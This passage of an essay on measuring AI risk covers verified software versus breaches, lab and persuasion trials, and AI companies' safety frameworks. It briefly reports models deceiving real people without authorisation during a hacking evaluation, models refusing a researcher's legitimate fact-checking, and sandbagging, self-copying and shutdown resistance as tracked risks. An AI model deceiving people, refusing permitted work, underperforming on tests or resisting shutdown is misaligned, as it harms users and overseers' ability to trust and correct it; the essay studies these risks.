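Another example, from 2018, involves processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program can detect them by timing its own operations. Kocher and colleagues (2019) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that these traces can reveal secrets a program should not be able to read. A processor's published design specifies the result of each instruction but generally not how long the instruction takes, so a proof based on that design did not cover the leak. The seL4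 proofs also leave out timing channels.

Both failures came from details that specialists had not thought to include, which should reduce confidence in any list of assumptions. But once the attacks were public, researchers could identify the missing detail and add it to the model, an advantage that computer security has over biology. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, modelled in detail how keys are installed and proved that the repaired Wi-Fi protocol was secure against attacks of this kind. Spectre was harder to deal with because the fault lay in the design of chips already in use, but researchers have since developed formal models of what processors may leak when they execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed.

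Andrew Dickson uses a Mars landing to illustrate the limits of proofs. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover in 2021. The tool could rule out software failures caused by certain programming errors, but not problems with the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, a mission with perfect software would still have about a 40 percent chance of failure.

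The example is a good reason not to assume that a spacecraft, power station or hospital is safe because its software has been verified, but it is less relevant to attacks. The weather on Mars can wreck a lander without affecting its software, but a hacker in another country can usually reach a power station's machinery only through its computers. To cause damage that way, the attacker has to get through the software, which is the part of the system that engineers can prove things about.

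### What preventing a breach rules out

Defenders of the contrast can therefore accept that damage is hard to specify and reply that nobody needs to specify it. Let B be the event that an attacker breaches a system, and let D be the damage from attacks that depend on a breach. Without a breach, D is zero, so for any positive amount x,

P(D > x) ≤ P(B).

If a proof rules out B, the damage D is also zero, whether people measure it in dollars, deaths or days without electricity. In the HACMS trials, engineers kept attackers away from a helicopter's flight controls without having to calculate how many people a crash might kill.

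Forbidding every breach is a conservative limit, since many breaches would do no harm. The limit is practical because legitimate work rarely requires reading a stranger's files or overwriting another program's memory. By contrast, the proposed rule about entering human cells would forbid useful gene therapies.

The reply is strongest when a proof rules out a breach, and weaker when a breach is only estimated to be unlikely. The expected damage is the probability of a breach multiplied by the average damage when one occurs. If a company cuts the probability from 10 percent to 1 percent, its expected damage falls to a tenth, provided that the average stays the same. But if a few enormous losses dominate the average, the company may not know how much damage to expect from the remaining 1 percent risk. The same problem arises with a proof if its world model is flawed.

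Engineers also cannot use the inequality to infer damage from a breach, only to rule out damage when no breach is possible. A test in which an AI agent takes over a simulated network therefore shows that a particular defence is inadequate, but not how much harm would follow.

Some of the costliest crimes involving computers require no breach. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of senior colleagues. The employee had permission to make payments, and the bank's computers worked as intended. The FBI's internet crime report for 2024 lists about $2.8 billion in reported losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier and request a payment. Some of those criminals first broke into an email account, while others simply sent a convincing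 message.

Dishonest employees can misuse access that their employer gave them, and an administrator can make a confidential file public by setting the wrong permissions. An attacker can flood a website with requests until genuine users cannot reach it. This violates availability, but each request may be legitimate by itself, so there may be no flaw to fix.

Engineers can make some of these harms possible to specify formally by changing the rules. A company might require two people to approve any payment above $10,000, then prove that its software never releases such a payment without both approvals. The rule would stop a criminal who deceives one of the approvers but not one who deceives both. The proof guarantees that two approvals were given, but no theorem about the software can establish that the approvers understood what they were approving.

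In August 2026, RANE (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried, without authorisation, to deceive real people in organisations during an AISI hacking evaluation. Checking only whether a model recovered the flag would not detect those attempts.

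## What trials with people can measure in biology and persuasion

A recovered flag shows that an AI agent can break into a system, but no comparable signal shows whether an AI model would help a beginner make a virus or talk a voter out of an opinion. Both outcomes depend on people, so researchers have borrowed the randomised controlled trial from medicine. They assign participants at random to conditions, such as working with or without AI, and compare the results. Because chance alone decides who gets the AI, any large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

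A trial doesn't require a formal specification of harm. It does require an outcome that researchers can measure and may ethically bring about.

### Stand-ins for a biological attack

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make and release a dangerous pathogen. They cannot study past cases either, because no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. So they use proxies, which become slower and more expensive as they get closer to what an attacker would have to do.

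The easiest proxy to administer is a set of written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, while recent AI models scored 55 to 61 percent. SecureBio says that how such scores translate into real-world risk is an open question.

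Question sets also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the evaluations of eight AI companies and found that the public benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the same answers. They found that many tasks no longer provided information about the best models, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are thought to matter most for real-world risk.

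Newer tests use messier material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which an agent must interpret raw data from routine experiments. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug and genomics research and asked agents to choose what to do next, without showing them what the laboratory did. They marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, and the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

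In other studies, participants plan a procedure or solve a biological problem on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) made this comparison across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

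The closest proxy is practical work with harmless materials. Such trials are rare, and those published before 2026 were very small, short or both.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in an equipped laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

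The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

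The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. When Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended nearly every session, the gap became statistically significant. That comparison is less trustworthy because excluding the others may have undone the balance that random assignment created between the groups.

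Final success is a coarse measure when so few people achieve it. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, the share of people who succeeded was higher in the AI group. The AI seems to have helped people start and make progress more than it helped them finish.

### What the null result leaves open

The main result was null, meaning that the trial did not detect a difference. AI may still have made one, because the confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

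The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed. With so few successes, the researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent needs about 320 people in each group, four times as many as each group had in this trial.

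Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that novices with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as novices without it, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few participants completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. It is still the best available evidence that these AI models did not make novices several times more successful at a typical task.

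How to interpret the result also depends on why the AI did not help more. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

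A better chatbot would change little if poor manual skill was the main obstacle, but the same trial with newer models might turn out differently if wrong answers were a large part of the problem. Based on the conversations, the second explanation is a serious possibility, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to the models available now.

The trial's conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would need to obtain, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more training or more skill with AI than the participants, two in five of whom in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

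### The distance from a score to a risk

Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviews hundreds of papers on this subject in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review concentrates on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. An earlier essay, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), describes the trials by Zhang's and Hong's teams as the most rigorous attempts yet to assess this risk empirically.

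Comparing those two trials with the question benchmarks gives a rough measure of part of that distance. On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, but novices using AI scored 28 percent, according to Hindustan Times. The score fell by about half when a beginner had to ask the questions and judge the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone also often beat novices who had their help on other tasks.

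The gain shrank further between on-screen tasks and laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues measured a fourfold gain in accuracy, but the interval for the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues excludes a gain that large. The two teams used different tasks and participants, so the comparison is only approximate, but it is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark gain as an equal gain in an attacker's chance of success in a risk model.

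Researchers have no measurements beyond the laboratory. Even if they repeated the novice trial a hundred times and knew AI's effect on those tasks almost exactly, their estimate of deaths would still depend on experts' forecasts of how many people would attempt an attack and how far a virus would spread.

### AI against professional persuaders

Persuasion trials can come closer than biology trials to the event people fear. Researchers can ethically try to change a volunteer's mind about a policy and measure the change by asking.

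*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether they were talking to an AI model or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

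The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, with a 95 percent interval of 3.1 to 6.1. Debaters who then spent eight hours with a coaching tool narrowed the gap with the AI but did not close it. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

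The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

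The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is less certain than the 14.7 pence difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

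Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect lasted. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of it remained after a month.

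### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. Most people who use a chatbot are asking for something else, such as a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

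- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

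The two studies are consistent, since both found that an AI model can change minds when it has someone's attention. The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject, so its 1-point average may include many who never did. If only one participant in ten did, for example, the average of 0.034 would be consistent with a shift of 0.34 among those who heard the arguments, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. The average is the right figure for estimating such a chatbot's effect on the public, but it is a poor measure of how persuasive each argument was.

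The design may also differ from a real campaign. This chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A company or government that wanted a particular result would push everyone the same way, and a one-point shift could decide a close vote.

Attention is scarce outside experiments too. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent of them replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 21 points, the average shift across everyone texted would have been about a third of a point. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that a campaign using AI spends $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100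 by traditional methods.

The midterm results are weaker evidence. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, over 90 percent of it to support Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli adds that polls had underestimated the Democrats in key races, the opposite of what effective Republican advertising would produce. But nobody knows how those candidates would have done without the advertisements, and watching an advertisement is different from having a conversation.

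### Why a changed opinion is not yet a harm

A change of opinion may never lead to a change of behaviour. In experiments before recent elections, roughly one in ten opposition supporters in Canada and Poland said they would switch their vote after talking to a partisan chatbot. But David Rand, a senior author of that research, told Vanguard (*AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025) that "voting intentions aren’t the same as actual votes". Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) for evidence that an AI model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Ranking models by how far they shift survey answers might therefore not show which ones most affect donations or votes.

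A confirmed change in behaviour or belief can be good or bad. The donation experiment raised more money for a children's charity, using the same method that one would use to study harmful influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Some models argued for the theory and others against it, and both kinds could change belief substantially. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative.

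Measuring people's beliefs shows how much they changed and in which direction. With a conspiracy theory, researchers can at least establish which direction leads away from the facts. The participants in the eight-week experiment discussed an economic policy, and people who know all the facts may still disagree about such a policy because they value different things.

Researchers could study the method of persuasion instead of the result. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. One way to detect manipulation is to count false statements. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with an automated fact-checker and found that accuracy varied widely between models. Participants' sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. But a count of false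 statements would miss a misleading selection of true ones, such as the accurate report about the vaccinated doctor.

Whether the persuasion did harm also depends on what it replaced. If an AI model's partly inaccurate argument replaces a worse one from a human campaigner, voters may end up better informed. Some harms may also not appear in individual people's answers about a policy. Experts interviewed in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* thought the midterm advertisements might have done their main damage by deepening divisions and eroding trust. Researchers could ask trial participants how much they trust the news, but a trial could not easily measure the effects of a whole country losing that trust.

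### Cost, speed and shelf life

A company that wants to test a new model before release may have only weeks. The trials differ greatly from automatically scored tests in what they would demand of it:

| Test | People | Time | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy hacking range | None during a run | Just over five hours and about $50 for the fastest run | Another run on a fresh copy |
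| Laboratory decisions, Reilly and colleagues | Biologists to check the tasks once | A median of 5 and 35 minutes per task for the two best models | Another run on the same 20 tasks |
| Laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks | New novices, because the first group has learned the tasks |
| Persuasion contests, Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 participants and 295 human persuaders | Seven months for four experiments | New conversations, perhaps reusing the results for human persuaders |
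| Covert persuasion, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | 3,160 participants | Eight weeks | New participants and another eight weeks |

The laboratory participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours of work in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would be about $450,000. GPT-6 Astra could finish the 20 laboratory decisions in under two hours at its median speed.

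Persuasion experiments are cheaper per person but can need many people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models using 19,145 participants, about 2,700 per model, and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Hiring skilled persuaders adds to the cost. In the donation experiment, the canvassers earned £140 an hour and held about 1,020 conversations with a median length of ten minutes, which implies about £24,000 for their talking time.

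Small effects are especially expensive to measure because they require large trials. A simple trial comparing two groups needs about 13,600 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Researchers can reduce that number by adjusting for participants' prior beliefs. But an effect too small for an affordable trial to detect could matter across an entire electorate.

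Automatic scoring does not guarantee precision either. Reilly and colleagues ran each model once on each of their 20 tasks, and their 95 percent interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34 to 48 percent. They could reduce the part of that uncertainty due to chance variation between runs by rerunning the test overnight, whereas Hong and colleagues would have to recruit another group and wait two months.

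AI companies release new models faster than researchers can finish such trials. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to OpenAI's GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week laboratory trial and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models. They published it in February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended. The subject matter can also delay research. Turner tried to have AI agents check the facts in the biosecurity review, but nearly every model refused some of the work because of the topic, so Turner finished the checking by hand.

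New models affect some of these results more than others. The finding that AI can out-persuade champion debaters will probably hold, since later models are unlikely to be less persuasive unless companies restrict them. The null result in the laboratory is less likely to last, because one better model could overturn it. The small effect of covert persuasion depends partly on how often people discuss politics with chatbots, so that finding could become outdated if people's habits change, even if the models stay the same.

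Researchers can sometimes update part of a trial without repeating it. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for the laboratory trial by comparing the accuracy of advice from 2025 and 2026 models. This is much faster than recruiting another 153 people, but it cannot show whether a novice would have recognised the better advice or followed it successfully.

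## How safety frameworks treat threats that are hard to measure

AI companies often have to decide whether to release a model before anyone could finish a trial of how it affects people. Several companies publish safety frameworks to guide those decisions. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company watches for, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a model above the threshold needs.

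A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. When a threat is hard to measure, a company can leave it out of the framework, add safeguards as a precaution, or ask people to judge each case on whatever evidence exists.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, the autonomy of AI models, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. It tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five conditions:

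- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could have done the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could not prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

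OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, not that they were unmeasurable. It added that many of these risks needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state laws on tracing AI-generated content.

But a threat can fail the severity condition because nobody can measure its harm. If a foreign government used a chatbot to swing an election, there would be no agreed way to convert the result into deaths or dollars. A gradual loss of trust in the news might also fail the last condition, because it would be neither sudden nor clearly irreversible.

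The difficulty of measurement more directly affected how OpenAI treats nuclear threats. OpenAI moved them to a list of "research categories", saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its tendency to deliberately underperform on safety tests. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for everything on the list, which does not include persuasion.

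Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. In the post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi strongly opposed removing persuasion from the core risks. Thezvi thinks that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is doomed to fail.

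OpenAI can reasonably judge that persuasion is not yet catastrophic. Trials give this view some support, since eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by only about one point. But researchers can measure persuasive ability, and have compared AI models with champion debaters and with each other. It is harder to see why OpenAI leaves persuasion off its research list, which is for threats that do not yet meet the conditions.

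### Anthropic's precaution over biology

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, used "if-then" rules. If a model passed a threshold, the company had to add specified safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's safety framework relied on tests chosen in advance. The version adopted that month required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below each capability threshold, so doubt alone could trigger stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and replies, and tighter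 security against theft of the model.

Anthropic (2026) describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

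A test can be good at ruling out a danger but poor at confirming it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model could help a novice make a weapon. Of the models that could, 99 percent would pass a quick test, but so would 80 percent of those that could not. If the company's model fails, the company can lower its estimate to about 5 percent. If the model passes, the estimate rises only to about 55 percent.

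OpenAI had similar doubts about hacking in 2026, but for a much shorter time than the nine months or more that Anthropic's doubts about biology had lasted. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it. A model can meet this threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing working exploits for them without human guidance. Testers can check each exploit, so a few weeks of work settled most of the question.

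The decision about Astra still took some judgement, because OpenAI's framework does not define "many" or "hardened".

### What precaution costs

Let p be the probability that a model has passed a threshold, C the cost of extra safeguards, and L the average loss that they would prevent if it has. On a simple expected-cost rule, the safeguards are worth adding if

pL > C.

Suppose the loss, L, would be $5 billion, and p is its probability. Safeguards that cost $50 million are worth adding if p is above 1 percent, so a company doesn't need to know whether p is 5 percent or 55 percent. If the only adequate safeguard is a pause that costs $2 billion, p has to exceed 40 percent, and the company does need to know. This rule can't be applied to manipulation until somebody chooses a value for L.

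Anthropic reports that it could add the 2025 safeguards at reasonable cost, but warns that a single company may be unable to provide the protections that more capable models will need. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case.

The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

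The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against known biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they were in 2025, so it no longer has to settle whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The policy asks companies for a "strong argument" for safety rather than listing in advance the tests a model must pass.

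### Manipulation in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As published in July 2025, it asks them to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, in words or numbers, and to set measurable levels of risk, called tiers, to help decide whether a model is acceptable. A developer who signs the code therefore cannot drop manipulation from the list just because it is hard to measure.

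In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets the EU code and a Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework restores manipulation as a risk category, a year after the company stopped tracking persuasion. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that distort public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

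In the document, OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of these three risks but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It argues that monitoring how people use a model after release often works better than testing the model beforehand.

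Monitoring can help a company detect coordinated persuasion. A single persuasive message looks the same whether an honest campaigner or a foreign agent requested it, but the company may notice hundreds of accounts producing similar messages. However, monitoring starts only after release, and a company cannot monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. It also doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which the company would withhold a model. OpenAI could test that ability before release by running conversations with volunteers, although the results would not show how much harm to expect.

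OpenAI's tiers still leave a lot to judgement. To reach the second biological tier, for example, a model must give novices "meaningful" help. The company decides based on test results, outside experts and the quality of the evidence as a whole. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as having done so, the same precaution Anthropic took.

### From an attacker to a test score

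Judgement is easier to inspect if a company writes down each step of its reasoning. Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and railway industries do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) adapted the method to cyberattacks. Its authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

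Goemans and colleagues offer a template for an inability argument, which claims that an AI system could not cause unacceptable cyber harm even without safeguards. They first divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Since nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, the developer has to monitor for novel attacks after release and be ready to take the system offline. They warn that harm might occur before the developer can respond, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

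For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The developer then replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, in this case two sets of hacking challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set a pass mark, testers measure or estimate how well people of different skill levels do on the challenges. The system fails the safety test if it raises a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above.

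Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that they brought out the system's full ability. This argument might be wrong if testers used poor prompts or too few tools, or if the system underperformed on purpose. Training the system on examples of successful attacks can help reveal hidden ability, but a hostile state may have better examples than the testers do.

At each step, the template also records "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. One defeater might be that a company eager to release a product chose tasks its system does badly. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false and suggest that later work could attach probabilities. If a case needs ten independent claims and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent.

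The cyber template also uses a qualitative standard for acceptable risk, because a number would look more rigorous than current methods can justify. So even for cyber harms, the template provides neither a formal guarantee nor a calculated probability of harm.

The same steps run into different problems in biology and manipulation:

| Step | Cyber | Biology | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the unacceptable outcome | A serious attack on infrastructure | An epidemic | Disputed, because honest persuasion can have the same effect |
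| Write a risk model | Many past attacks to draw on | Clear stages but few past attacks | An influence campaign fits, but a misleading true story may have no attacker |
| Choose a proxy task | Break into a copy of a real system | Answer questions or do harmless laboratory work | Change volunteers' opinions or donations |
| Set a pass mark | Scores of attackers at different skill levels | Scores of novices and experts, with no real attack to compare them with | Scores of human persuaders, with no level at which harm begins |
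| Run the test | Hours | Months for laboratory work | Weeks or months |

In biology, the weakest claim is that the proxy task represents the real one. A developer can show that novices with AI failed to complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks, but cannot test whether success would have led to an epidemic. Taking a model offline also would not stop a virus that had already been released.

The argument about manipulation fails at an earlier step, defining an unacceptable outcome. The later steps work fairly well, and under them an inability argument has already failed because AI did better than champion debaters. But developers can't interpret that failure unless they can say which changes of opinion are harmful.

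The strongest models can no longer pass the cyber version either. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, so it cannot claim that the model lacks the relevant abilities. It must now argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model would behave well despite its abilities. Goemans and colleagues mention both arguments but do not develop them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists measures that could support these arguments, including alignment tests, monitoring and protections against misuse.

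### Omitted threats and movable thresholds

Critics of measurability conditions worry that companies will pay attention only to what they can measure. The frameworks partly support this worry. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, but it still tracks AI self-improvement, which is also hard to measure. One threshold for self-improvement is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

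Anthropic's current policy fits the worry even less well. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It has none for manipulation or cyberattacks, even though cyberattacks have the best tests. Measurability alone therefore does not explain which threats companies list. It more clearly affected how quickly they could settle a doubt, as with Astra.

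The opposite worry is that a company can reinterpret a vague threshold when a model approaches it. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI tools doubled it, keeping it steady. AI would be responsible for half of all progress, yet the model would not have crossed the threshold.

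Anthropic says it revised the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady rate does not show. That reason is sensible, but Anthropic was revising a threshold that applies to its own models. In February, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. It responded to this doubt by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

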